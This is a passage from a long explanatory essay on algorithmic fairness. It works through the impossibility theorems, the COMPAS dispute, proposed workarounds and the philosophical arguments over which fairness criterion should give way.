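Group B: (0.2/0.8) × (0.25/0.75) × 0.6 = 0.05

The odds are 1 in Group A and one quarter in Group B, so Group A's false positive rate is four times as high.

Suppose the designers now want both groups to have a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 40%. Group A already has these rates. Group B has 800 people without the outcome, so the system must wrongly flag 160 of them instead of 40.

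| Group B | Original system | With Group A's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 120 | 120 |
| False negatives | 80 | 80 |
| False positives | 40 | 160 |
| True negatives | 760 | 640 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 43% |

The error rates now match, but a flag is right for only 120 of 280 people in Group B, or about 43%, while in Group A it is still right 75% of the time. An official who knew this would have good reason to take a Group B flag less seriously. The change also falsely flags 120 more people in Group B and benefits nobody in Group A. Designers would normally look for a less wasteful way to equalise the rates, but any method has to satisfy the same equation.

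Berk and colleagues built a similar example about parole. Half of 1,000 women fail on parole, and the tool is wrong about 40% of those who fail and 40% of those who succeed. The researchers then doubled the number of failures to represent men, changing nothing else. The error rates stay at 40%, but predictions of failure are wrong 25% of the time for men and 40% for women. Predictions of success are wrong 57% of the time for men and 40% for women. If officials release the people predicted to succeed, they will be wrong about the men more often than the women, which some people would call unfair to women.

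The identity also holds for COMPAS, as it must:

Black defendants: (1,901/1,795) × (805/1,369) × (1,369/1,901) = 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448

White defendants: (966/1,488) × (349/505) × (505/966) = 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

These are the false positive rates that ProPublica published. The Black false positive rate is 1.91 times the white one, and this ratio is the product of three factors. The difference in the odds of a new arrest contributes 1.63, and the difference in false negative rates contributes 1.38. The PPV term contributes 0.85, which narrows the gap slightly, because flags were a little more reliable for Black defendants. If COMPAS had achieved the same PPV and the same false negative rate in both groups, the gap would have been smaller but still large, at 1.63 to 1. Unequal base rates therefore made some imbalance unavoidable, but its size also depended on how the scores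 were spread and where the threshold fell.

Northpointe could have equalised the false positive rates and kept equal predictive values, but only by letting the false negative rates diverge. Chouldechova calculated that the false negative rate for Black defendants would have risen from 28% to around 70%, which means the tool would have missed most of those who were going to be arrested again. A county that bought the tool to prevent crime would hardly have accepted that.

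Long uses a less charged example to show why the gap appears. Suppose the organisers of a caving trip want to exclude anyone over six feet tall but know only the length of people's strides, and suppose a given stride means the same chance of being that tall for men and women. Among people short enough for the trip, a cut-off might wrongly exclude 20 of 100 women and 40 of 80 men, giving false positive rates of 20% and 50%. Men have longer strides on average, so more of them exceed the cut-off, including more who are not too tall. Fewer men are short enough for the trip, which raises their rate further. The rates differ even though nobody has overestimated a man's height at any given stride.

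The group with the higher base rate usually has the higher false positive rate. Long presents this as a general rule, but it has exceptions. If every member of Group A scored 0.5, and a quarter of Group B scored 0.8 while the rest scored 0, both sets of scores could be perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 0.6, the system would flag nobody in Group A, so the only false positives would be in Group B, which has the lower base rate. Chouldechova's identity allows this because it doesn't specify which group has the higher false positive rate.

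The equation does allow both kinds of fairness at once if a flag is never wrong. PPV is then 100% in both groups, the middle term is zero, and the false positive rate is zero whatever the base rates are. The false negative rates could then be equal as well. Such a tool could miss some people who reoffend, but it could never flag anyone who would not, and COMPAS was far less accurate than that.

### The conflict without a threshold

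Flags depend on thresholds, but a court would not avoid the problem by showing judges the score without the labels, as Kleinberg and colleagues proved. They asked when a score can be calibrated within groups and also meet both balance conditions, which apply the idea of equal error rates to average scores.

If the score is calibrated, then out of 100 people in one group who all have a score of 0.3, 30 have the outcome. Their scores also add up to 30. The same is true at every other score, so the scores of everyone in the group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. Dividing both totals by the size of the group shows that its average score equals its base rate, p.

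Now let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. People with the outcome make up a share p of the group, so the group's average score is p·x + (1 − p)·y. Calibration therefore requires:

p·x + (1 − p)·y = p

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, while p may differ. Writing the equation once for each group and subtracting one from the other gives:

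(p_A − p_B)·x − (p_A − p_B)·y = p_A − p_B

If the base rates differ, both sides can be divided by p_A − p_B, which leaves:

x − y = 1

Scores run from 0 to 1, so the averages x and y can differ by 1 only if x = 1 and y = 0. This means everyone with the outcome must have a score of 1, and everyone without it must have a score of 0. No tool that forecasts human behaviour comes close to such perfect prediction.

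If the base rates are equal, the subtraction gives 0 = 0 and rules nothing out. A developer could then satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the shared base rate as their score, but that score would be useless to a judge. More informative scores may also satisfy the conditions, but equal base rates don't guarantee that they will. A careless developer could still build a tool that makes more mistakes about one group.

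Suppose the base rates are unequal, but people with the outcome have an average score of 0.7 in both Group A and Group B. By the equation, calibration then requires everyone else to have an average score of 0.3 in Group A and 0.075 in Group B. This is the same four-to-one ratio as for the false positive rates, because each group's odds of the outcome are the same as before.

The proof covers any method of assigning scores, whether or not it uses group membership. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it also applies to human decision-makers. A court that replaced COMPAS with its judges' own estimates of risk would face the same conflict, and would probably find it harder to notice, because judges don't usually record their estimates as numbers. The researchers also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal.

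Either side of the COMPAS dispute could cite the theorem. Northpointe could argue that no one should blame it for failing to do the impossible, and ProPublica that a tool which must harm one group more than another should not be used to jail people. Kleinberg and colleagues took neither side and said they were not recommending a way to handle the conflict. Their proof gives no reason to prefer any one of the three conditions.

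### Demographic parity conflicts with the other criteria too

Demographic parity, which would require COMPAS to flag equal shares of Black and white defendants, played little part in the dispute. The software flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white ones, but the criterion suits hiring and admissions better than bail. Employers and colleges may want it together with another fairness criterion.

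It conflicts with equal error rates for a simple reason. The share of a group that the system flags is p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have the same error rates, the difference between the shares flagged works out as:

(p_A − p_B) × (1 − FNR − FPR)

In the example with equalised error rates, the system flags 40% of Group A and 28% of Group B, a difference of 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 percentage points. The difference disappears only if the base rates are equal or if 1 − FNR equals FPR. In the second case, the system flags people with the outcome as often as people without it, which is no better than flagging at random. Even with perfect prediction, the shares flagged differ by the full difference in base rates.

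Demographic parity and calibration conflict even more sharply, because neither perfect prediction nor a useless score can satisfy both when base rates differ. Demographic parity requires two groups to have the same distribution of scores, and therefore the same average score. A calibrated score's average within each group equals that group's base rate, so both criteria can hold only if the base rates are equal.

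*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) sets out all three conflicts together. When base rates differ, each pair of fairness criteria can be met only in the circumstances below.

| Pair of criteria | What would allow both to hold despite different base rates |
|---|---|
| Calibration and equal error rates | Perfect prediction |
| Demographic parity and equal error rates | A score that says nothing about the outcome |
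| Demographic parity and calibration | Nothing |

These results apply to whole scores, so they require demographic parity and equal error rates to hold at every threshold. An organisation that uses only one threshold can sometimes have both calibration and demographic parity. Suppose 400 people in Group A score 0.8 and 600 score 0.3, while 400 people in Group B score 0.4 and 600 score about 0.07. Both sets of scores can be calibrated, with base rates of 50% and 20%, and a threshold of 0.35 would flag 40% of each group. But a flag would then be right 80% of the time in Group A and 40% of the time in Group B. An employer might accept that in order to hire from both groups equally, but a judge who saw only the flag would be badly misled about a defendant's risk.

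Matsui Smola and Smola also prove, more generally, that if the data for two groups differ in any way, a system that passes every fairness test on a finite list will fail some other test, even if the base rates are equal. They describe the difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with very many dimensions. Each fairness criterion checks for a difference in one direction, and a finite list always leaves some directions unchecked. This is a good argument against certifying a system as fair because it passed a checklist. It is less worrying than the conflict over COMPAS, though, because many of the unchecked criteria would compare obscure combinations of people's features that have no moral importance.

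### Testing researchers found the conflict first

The same conflict arises outside artificial intelligence. A college entrance exam or an aptitude test works like a risk score, except that it predicts a good outcome. The institution accepts people above a cut-off and later finds out who does well. Researchers who studied these tests in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of fairness and, as Matsui Smola and Smola recount, showed that they could not all hold at once. Darlington and Thorndike each published on the subject in 1971, Cole in 1973, and Petersen and Novick in 1976.

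Long found an especially close match in a 1976 paper by Hunter and Schmidt, who wrote that two definitions, roughly calibration and equal false positive rates, "almost invariably conflict". A National Research Council committee discussed the issue again in a 1989 report on the General Aptitude Test Battery. Long thinks that recent work on machine learning has largely ignored these discussions. Kleinberg and colleagues credit Northpointe's researchers with observing that error rates are typically hard to equalise when base rates differ significantly, and offer their own theorem as an explanation.

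The 2016 researchers added short proofs that apply to any score, and they had a public dataset that showed the conflict affecting people in jail. But people had known about the problem for half a century without agreeing on a solution, which suggests that more mathematics alone won't settle it.

### What the base rates in the data measure

All these results depend on a difference in base rates, so it matters where that difference comes from. The Broward County base rates measure new arrests, and many crimes never lead to an arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Some of the defendants whom ProPublica counted as not reoffending had probably reoffended without being arrested.

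This would do little harm to the comparison if the police caught offenders equally often in both groups, but if they don't, the figures could be badly wrong. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 people reoffend in both Group A and Group B, but the police patrol Group A's neighbourhoods more heavily and arrest 500 of its reoffenders, compared with 200 in Group B. The records would show base rates of 50% and 20%, as in the invented table, although the two groups behaved identically. A score calibrated to those records would make Group A look much more dangerous. The base rates of actual reoffending would be equal, so the theorems would not rule out a score that met all the criteria, but nobody could build or check such a score from the arrest records alone.

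The real gap in offending could be larger or smaller than the gap in arrests, and the Broward data can't show which. ProPublica's claim that the software wrongly flagged 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend is therefore about defendants with no new arrest. Northpointe's claim that a score carried the same risk of reoffending for both groups is likewise about the risk of a new arrest. Neither side could avoid this problem, and Barenstein's correction doesn't solve it, because it removes people the reporters should not have included but doesn't change how reoffending is defined.

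The court's decision can also change the outcome that the tool is meant to predict. A defendant who stays in jail because of a high score cannot commit an offence outside. ProPublica tried to allow for time in custody, but Long notes a more basic problem. When the outcome depends on the decision, it becomes unclear what the correct decision would have been.

Even a perfectly measured base rate may result from injustice. If discrimination in schools or housing had pushed more people in one group towards crime, that group would have a higher p, and both proofs would still hold.

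## Can the conflict between fairness criteria be made small or avoided?

The impossibility proofs assume that rates must match exactly and that a single output must satisfy every criterion. They also treat the tool's accuracy and the groups' base rates as fixed. Researchers have tried relaxing each of these assumptions, and some of their methods let a system meet, or nearly meet, criteria that conflict in theory. These methods usually leave some people worse off, often those in the group for which the tool worked better.

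### Allowing a small difference

Few people would call a court's software unfair because its false positive rate was 20% for one group and 21% for another. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) asked what is possible when false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values only have to be close across groups.

Bell and colleagues first used Chouldechova's identity to list the combinations of the three rates, in whole percentages, that two groups could have while staying within a given margin of each other. They call these combinations "models", but each is only a set of figures that the identity allows. With no margin, they found 3,640 combinations, all for groups with equal base rates. With a margin of ten percentage points, they found 199,314. With a margin of five points, there were many combinations as long as the base rates differed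 by less than 20 points, especially when both were near 50%.

A small margin can make a large difference when predictive values are high. When flags are right 90% of the time, there are nine true positives for every false one. At 95%, there are 19. A five-point difference in predictive value can therefore offset odds of the outcome that are twice as high in one group. For a weaker tool, the difference between 60% and 65% offsets a ratio of only about 1.2.

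Even for a tool as weak as COMPAS, the identity would allow the gaps between Black and white defendants to be no more than about five percentage points on each measure. Suppose the white defendants' figures stayed as ProPublica published them, while 64% of flagged Black defendants were rearrested and the software missed 52.7% of the Black defendants who were rearrested. The Black false positive rate would then be 28.2%, compared with 23.5% for white defendants. But the software would miss more than half of the Black defendants who were rearrested, up from 28%.

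Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets, covering Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese pupils, Taiwanese borrowers, Bangladeshi patients at risk of diabetes, and an American household survey. They paired each outcome with attributes such as sex, race or rural residence, which gave 32 cases. In each case, a program looked for a list of people to flag in which at most 70% had the outcome and every group's rates were between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. It found such lists for at least some list lengths in 29 cases, and for every length in 15 of them.

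The base-rate gap in percentage points was a poor predictor of whether a list would work. In the Ukrainian-language exam, the base rates were 4.3% for female students and 10.7% for male students, and no list worked. In mathematics, the gap was nearly twice as wide, with base rates of 39.9% for rural students and 28.1% for urban students, but lists covering anything from 5% to 90% of students worked. Chouldechova's identity uses the odds, which differed by a factor of 2.7 in the first exam and only 1.7 in the second.

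The program knew everyone's outcome before it chose whom to flag, whereas courts and lenders must decide without knowing. The 29 successes therefore show that fair lists existed, but not that anyone could have drawn them up in advance. Bell and colleagues leave open how to train a model that could do this. Someone also has to choose the margin. If each group contains 10,000 people who will not be arrested, a five-percentage-point gap in false positive rates means 500 more people are wrongly flagged in one group than in the other.

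### Asking different things of the score and the decision

A court may want calibrated scores so that judges can interpret them, and equal error rates because errors put people in jail. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) point out that calibration can apply to the score and equal error rates to the decision based on it.

In the version of the invented system with equalised error rates, both groups have a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 40%. Suppose the developer gives every flagged member of a group the same score, equal to the share of the group's flagged members who have the outcome, and does the same for those not flagged.

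| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 people, score 0.75 | 280 people, score 0.43 |
| Not flagged | 600 people, score 0.33 | 720 people, score 0.11 |

These scores are calibrated by construction. A court that flags everyone with a score of at least 0.4 flags exactly the people in the top row, so its error rates are also equal across the two groups. This doesn't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, whose theorem is about average scores. Among people without the outcome, the average score is still 0.42 in Group A and 0.17 in Group B.

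The method works only if, in each group, the court's threshold is above the outcome rate of the people not flagged and no higher than the outcome rate of the people flagged. Here the threshold must be between 0.33 and 0.43. A court with a threshold of 0.5 would flag nobody in Group B. Reich and Vijaykumar show that more accurate predictions enlarge the set of workable error rates. But if the court considers one kind of mistake much worse than the other, the only solutions may be to flag everyone or no one.

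They applied a more refined version of the method to the Broward County scores, with a threshold of 0.54, and removed the racial gap in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. COMPAS could therefore have had both properties that ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing about, provided that equal error rates were required of the decisions and calibration of the scores.

A second test shows more clearly who would be worse off. Reich and Vijaykumar used a national American survey to predict whether people would be able to pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. An imaginary lender approved anyone with a score above about 0.9. The only fairness requirement was that creditworthy people have the same chance of a loan whether or not they had studied beyond secondary school.

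| Method | Creditworthy applicants approved, more educated | Creditworthy applicants approved, less educated | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data, no fairness requirement | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
| All data, calibrated scores and equal approval rates | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Sensitive data left out, no fairness requirement | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

The lender's loss rose by about 3%, and creditworthy applicants with more education lost some of their advantage. Leaving out sensitive data, a common attempt at fairness, was worse for both groups and for the lender.

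The method also has drawbacks that the table doesn't show. It has to randomise some scores, so two people with identical records can receive different ones. Predictive values remain unequal, as they must when error rates match, and an official who sees the scores will know this. The developer must also know the threshold in advance. Reich and Vijaykumar's method can allow for some uncertainty about the threshold by giving nobody a score near its expected value, but this makes the scores less accurate.

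### Withholding information at random

A developer who wants the score itself to be as fair as possible can keep it calibrated and equalise one kind of error. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows how to do this by discarding information.

Suppose people with the outcome have an average score of 0.7 in Group A and 0.6 in Group B, so the system recognises them less well in Group B. The developer tosses a coin for each member of Group A. If it lands heads, the system replaces the person's score with 0.5, the group's base rate. The average score of people with the outcome in Group A then falls to 0.6, matching Group B. The scores stay calibrated because half of the people randomly given 0.5 have the outcome.

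The other error, the average score among people without the outcome, gets worse. Calibration means that this average was originally 0.3 in Group A and 0.1 in Group B. The coin tosses raise Group A's average to 0.4, which widens the gap between the groups from 0.2 to 0.3.

This method harms people in the group whose outcomes the system predicted more accurately. A member of Group A with a score of 0.05 has a 50% chance of being treated as if the score were 0.5, which could mean jail, and nobody in Group B benefits. Pleiss and colleagues were unhappy with this, but they proved that if the original predictions can't be improved, no other method of meeting both requirements makes fewer errors.

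In a test on income data, equalising false negatives between men and women widened the gap in false positives. On COMPAS data, the same method could not equalise false positives between white and Black defendants. Even giving every white defendant the group's base rate, which is the least informative calibrated score, would not have raised the average score of white defendants without a new arrest to that of their Black counterparts.

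*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) proposes a less arbitrary method, which avoids the coin tosses by setting a separate limit for each group on how much information the system may use about a person. The method still equalises only one error rate, or a weighted combination of the two.

### Setting a different threshold for each group

A simpler approach leaves the scores alone and flags people in one group at a higher score than people in the other. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues studied this approach in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017). They proved that if a court must detain equal shares of each group, or keep false positive rates equal across groups, it prevents the most violent crime by setting a separate threshold for each group. Without a fairness requirement, the best rule is a single threshold for everyone.

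They estimated the size of the trade-off using data on 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward County. They trained their own model, without race as an input, to predict an arrest for a violent crime within two years, and required every rule to detain 30% of defendants. With a single threshold, the rule detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among people who were not arrested for a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white ones. The table shows the results of imposing three fairness requirements separately.

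| Requirement | Detainees whom the single threshold would have released | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Because the number of detainees was fixed, each lower-risk person detained took the place of a higher-risk person who went free. The increases are relative, so 9% means 109 violent crimes for every 100 under the single threshold.

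These estimates depend on some debatable choices. The data record arrests, which are an imperfect measure of crime. They also cover two years, which is longer than most people wait for trial, so detention would not have prevented all the crimes counted. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also say that they measured only immediate effects. If someone loses a job because of jail and becomes more likely to commit a crime later, their calculation leaves that out. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because any rule that departs from the crime-minimising threshold must prevent less crime, at least according to the model's predictions.

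*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) adds that the new thresholds will typically be wrong for both communities. A community that thought it worth detaining four people to prevent one violent crime would choose a threshold of 25%. Equalising false positive rates would move the threshold away from 25% for reasons unrelated to the community's own view of that trade-off.

The main legal objection to separate thresholds is that they treat people differently because of their group. If a court detained white defendants at a score of 4 and Black defendants at 6, a white defendant with a score of 5 could say that race was the reason for the detention. American courts scrutinise official racial classifications very strictly under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, so a county would have trouble defending such a rule. In hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids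 employers to use different cut-offs for employment tests, or to adjust the scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

The objection also applies to methods that keep a single threshold. Reich and Vijaykumar's procedure alters scores separately for each group, and Pleiss and colleagues' method randomizes predictions only for the group with the better predictions. In hiring, the ban on adjusting scores would be an obstacle to both.

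If heavier policing inflates the recorded risk of Black defendants, using the same threshold for everyone holds them to a harsher standard, and a higher threshold for them might correct this. But the right size of the correction can't be determined from arrest data alone.

### Better prediction and smaller gaps in base rates

Developers could avoid most of these drawbacks by making the system's predictions more accurate. It would also help if the groups' base rates moved closer together, which would require changes outside the software. The table applies Chouldechova's identity to the original invented system, keeping the false negative rate at 40%.

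| | False positive rate, Group A | False positive rate, Group B | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 20% | 5% | 15 points | 4.0 |
| Flags right 90% of the time instead of 75% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 5 points | 4.0 |
| Group A's base rate 35% instead of 50% | 10.8% | 5% | 5.8 points | 2.2 |

With better prediction, many innocent people in both groups avoid being flagged, but those in Group A are still four times as likely to be flagged as those in Group B. A newspaper could therefore publish the same headline about this ratio even if the tool were much less harmful. A smaller difference in base rates reduces both the gap and the ratio between the groups' false positive rates.

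Matsui Smola and Smola derive a similar rule for calibrated scores. The groups' average scores can differ among people with the outcome and among people without it. A weighted average of these two differences equals the base-rate gap multiplied by the sum of the two average errors in one group. Halving either the base-rate gap or the errors halves this weighted average.

Better prediction did less to make approximate fairness possible in the datasets that Bell and colleagues searched. Raising the maximum predictive value from 70% to 85% widened the range of workable lists in five of the 32 cases, narrowed it in two and made no difference in the rest. For COMPAS, Pleiss and colleagues thought it would be most useful to collect more data or better features for the group with the less accurate predictions. That could help, but people's future behaviour may be hard to predict even with better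 data.

Developers can sometimes change the base rates by choosing a different target variable, but this may not reduce the conflict. In ProPublica's counts for Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again for any offence. For violent offences, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives 21% and 12%. The gap is smaller in percentage points, but the odds ratio rises from 1.6 to 1.9.

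Narrowing a real difference in offending is a job for schools, employers and social services, and could take decades. Even equal base rates would not guarantee equal detention or error rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two groups with the same average risk, one of which had more people at very high risk. When they applied a single threshold to both, that group had a higher detention rate and a higher false positive rate.

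### Why no finite checklist can certify fairness

The finite-checklist theorem by Matsui Smola and Smola shows that an organisation cannot avoid choosing among fairness criteria by testing as many as it can, if the groups' data differ and can take infinitely many values. Their proof uses an arrow between two points, each a kind of average of one group's data. Testing criteria is like measuring how far a flagpole leans north and how far it leans east, which can give zero both times without showing how tall the flagpole is. One more measurement would give the flagpole's height, but the arrow is in a space with infinitely many directions, so a finite number of measurements cannot cover them all.

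In practice, a short list of criteria can still capture most of the difference. Matsui Smola and Smola used the directions in which people's data varied most as criteria, and calculated how many were needed to account for 90% of the arrow's squared length. They needed two for Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data, 12 for men and women in a dataset on income, and 30 for white and non-white respondents in a California survey. But these criteria are mathematical directions, and a court might struggle to say what any of them means.

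Another idea, for which developers have many techniques, is to remove information about group membership from the data so that any model trained on it will be fair. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if base rates differ and the data has the same distribution in both groups, both overall and among people with the same outcome, then the data can't predict the outcome at all.

Removing only some of the information leaves a trade-off. For a yes/no decision, they define predictive signal as the true positive rate (the share of people with the outcome who are flagged) minus the false positive rate. It is 0 for random guesses and 1 for perfect prediction. Unfairness is the gap between the shares of each group flagged, plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. They prove that:

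unfairness ≥ base-rate gap × predictive signal

In the invented system with equal error rates, the signal is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and the base-rate gap is 0.3, so unfairness must be at least 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The system flags 40% of Group A and 28% of Group B, a gap of exactly 0.12. The developer could halve the unfairness by giving the same decision to a randomly chosen half of all the people, but this would also halve the signal.

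The researchers tested the trade-off on ten random splits of each of the three datasets. In all 30 tests, making error rates exactly equal caused a loss only in the group that was easier to predict, much as the coin tosses did.

### Is every difference between groups unfair?

A perfect predictor would flag 50% of Group A and 20% of Group B. Its unfairness by this measure is 0.3, two and a half times that of the system that misses 40% of the people with the outcome, because the measure includes demographic parity (equal selection rates). If the measure counted only error rates, the perfect predictor's unfairness would be zero. The theorem is correct, but it describes a trade-off between prediction and fairness only for people who consider equal selection rates part of fairness.

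Even more things count as unfair under the arrow. If one group of patients has more kidney disease than another, their data differ, and some criterion will reflect the difference. A care programme that enrols more people from the sicker group is working as intended. The difference in illness may well result from an injustice, but ignoring it when assigning nurses would be a further injustice.

Similar data does not guarantee fair treatment either. In the health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs, but those costs did not show how much sicker the Black patients were.

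Matsui Smola and Smola accept part of this. They write that whether a difference between groups matters for a decision depends on the application, and they recommend choosing criteria deliberately for the people affected. They also note that a finite checklist can certify a limited set of criteria. For example, a hospital that cares only about the averages of ten recorded features can check all ten and be finished, but it would first have to justify leaving everything else off the list.

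## Which fairness criterion should give way?

A court usually can't have both calibrated scores and equal error rates, so it has to decide which matters more. Some philosophers think error rates are irrelevant to fairness, in which case there is no conflict. Others think the choice depends on what happens to the people a system flags, and still others think nobody should begin by choosing a criterion.

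### The case for calibration

Long argues that a high false positive rate gives nobody grounds to complain of unfairness to their group. He imagines a lecturer grading two sections of a course, in which every paper deserves either an A or a B. In both sections, 20% of the papers that get a B deserved an A.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserved an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserved a B | 10 | 20 |
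| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserved an A | 2 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in Section 2 who deserved an A and got a B, complains that A students in his section were four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the lecturer applied the same standards there. Suppose the lecturer had marked Section 1 more harshly and given 12 Bs, three of them wrong. The false positive rate in Section 1 would still be only 15%, yet Filbert would be better off in Section 2. Long concludes that unequal false positive rates do not by themselves show unfairness.

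He thinks equal rates appeal to people because they resemble a fair lottery. If the organisers of his caving trip knew that 150 people were short enough to go but had room for only 120, men and women should have the same one-in-five chance of missing out. But a court doesn't know which defendants are harmless, so it can't hold a lottery among them.

For Long, fairness depends on the threshold, which should reflect how bad each kind of mistake is. In the simplest version of his model, a court should detain people whose risk is above:

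cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

Chouldechova cited estimates of how much worse it is to miss a reoffender than to detain someone who wouldn't reoffend, and by this formula they would put the threshold anywhere from about 6% to 28%. If each kind of mistake is equally harmful whoever the defendant is, everyone should face the same threshold, and miscalibration breaks that rule without the judge noticing. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% risk for white defendants but 60% for Black defendants, and a judge detains everyone who scores 8. The judge then accepts a 40% chance of error for the Black defendants and 20% for the white ones.

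The weak point in Long's argument is that it holds Filbert's paper fixed. His paper would have received the same grade in either section, but the A papers in Section 2 must have been harder to recognise than those in Section 1, or the lecturer would have misjudged a similar share of A papers in both. Holding the paper fixed is harmless if students ended up in their sections by chance. But race can affect how often the police stop someone, and therefore the record behind the score. A Black defendant who wonders what score a white person in the same position would have received can't assume the record would have been the same.

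### People, coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) tries to show that calibration is the only common statistical criterion that fairness could require. He imagines randomly giving each person a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly assigning each person to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other method could be expected to predict as well.

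In Room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In Room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, 9 + 1 = 10 people get heads in Room A and 6 + 4 = 10 in Room B, so the base rate is 50% in both.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people with heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
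| Average score of people with tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Tails predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| All predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

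Each row is a proposed fairness criterion, and the rooms differ on all ten. The algorithm makes more mistakes in Room B because the coins there are closer to 50/50, which makes their outcomes harder to predict. The algorithm satisfies only calibration within groups. Since it is plainly fair to the people in both rooms, Hedden concludes that none of the other criteria is necessary for fairness, though failing one may still be evidence that something is wrong.

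One could object that nobody makes a decision about these people, so the question of fairness doesn't arise. Hedden replies that this concedes his point, and that attaching prizes or penalties to the predictions would not make the algorithm unfair. He also admits that the example is unrealistic. Rooms have no history of oppression and don't affect anyone's coin, whereas race and gender influence both what people do and what their records contain. He thinks this doesn't matter, because one fair algorithm that violates a criterion shows that the criterion isn't necessary for fairness.

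Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi disputed this in a paper that Hertweck (2023) summarises in *People are not coins*. They argue that morally different types of prediction need different fairness constraints. A coin's label gives the chance for that particular coin, while a risk score of 0.3 is based on what happened to other people with similar records. A criterion that is unnecessary when everyone's true chance is known could therefore still matter when a court judges people by what others did.

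Hedden's example is also an easy test for calibration, because he stipulates that the labels are accurate. He acknowledges that the example offers no positive argument for calibration, and relies instead on the intuition that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen doubts even that intuition. He argues that people don't think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and sees no clear reason to judge algorithms differently.

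Even if calibration is necessary, it doesn't guarantee much. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, by Corbett-Davies and Goel, compares some calibrated scores to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in minority neighbourhoods. Suppose half the applicants in such a neighbourhood have a 95% chance of repaying and half have a 45% chance. If a bank ignores their incomes and gives them all a score of 0.7, its scores are calibrated. But if it lends only to applicants who score above 0.8, it rejects all of them, including those with a 95% chance of repaying.

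Calibration is also often easy to achieve. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt show in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that, in many settings, ordinary training produces scores calibrated by group. They also prove that the closer a score gets to the best possible predictor, the more it violates the other criteria. A company that promises calibration may therefore be promising little more than a competently trained model.

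### The case for looking at errors

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) thinks Northpointe and ProPublica were measuring different things. The predictive value of a flag helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant. But in her view fairness is mostly about how the judge treats people, which also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. She describes a doctor who recommended rabies shots for a baby after the family found a bat in the house. The doctor thought it very unlikely that the baby had rabies, but the disease is fatal without prompt treatment. Similarly, a juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch should find him liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one.

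Hellman therefore compares the balance between the two kinds of error. In ProPublica's figures, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants, but only half the false negative rate for white defendants. This looks like a jury that convicts Black defendants when guilt is probable but requires proof beyond reasonable doubt for white defendants.

Hellman accepts that a difference in error ratios between groups can mislead. Error rates cover everyone in a group, including people whose risk is far from the threshold, so a court can apply the same standard to everyone and still get different ratios. She treats the disparity as a warning that gives a court an extra reason to check whether its data are biased and whether it is compounding an earlier injustice. For example, if people who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts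 the abuse against them makes them suffer for it again.

Hedden's coins don't refute this more modest claim, because Hellman never says that equal ratios are necessary for fairness. Nobody has wronged the people in either room, so a difference in ratios there wouldn't be a concern. Her argument is less helpful once a court has checked its data and has to decide whom to release. She recommends making predictions more accurate, if necessary by letting the software take account of race. This could help because unstable housing, for instance, might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones. Hellman argues that American law allows more use of race in this way than developers assume.

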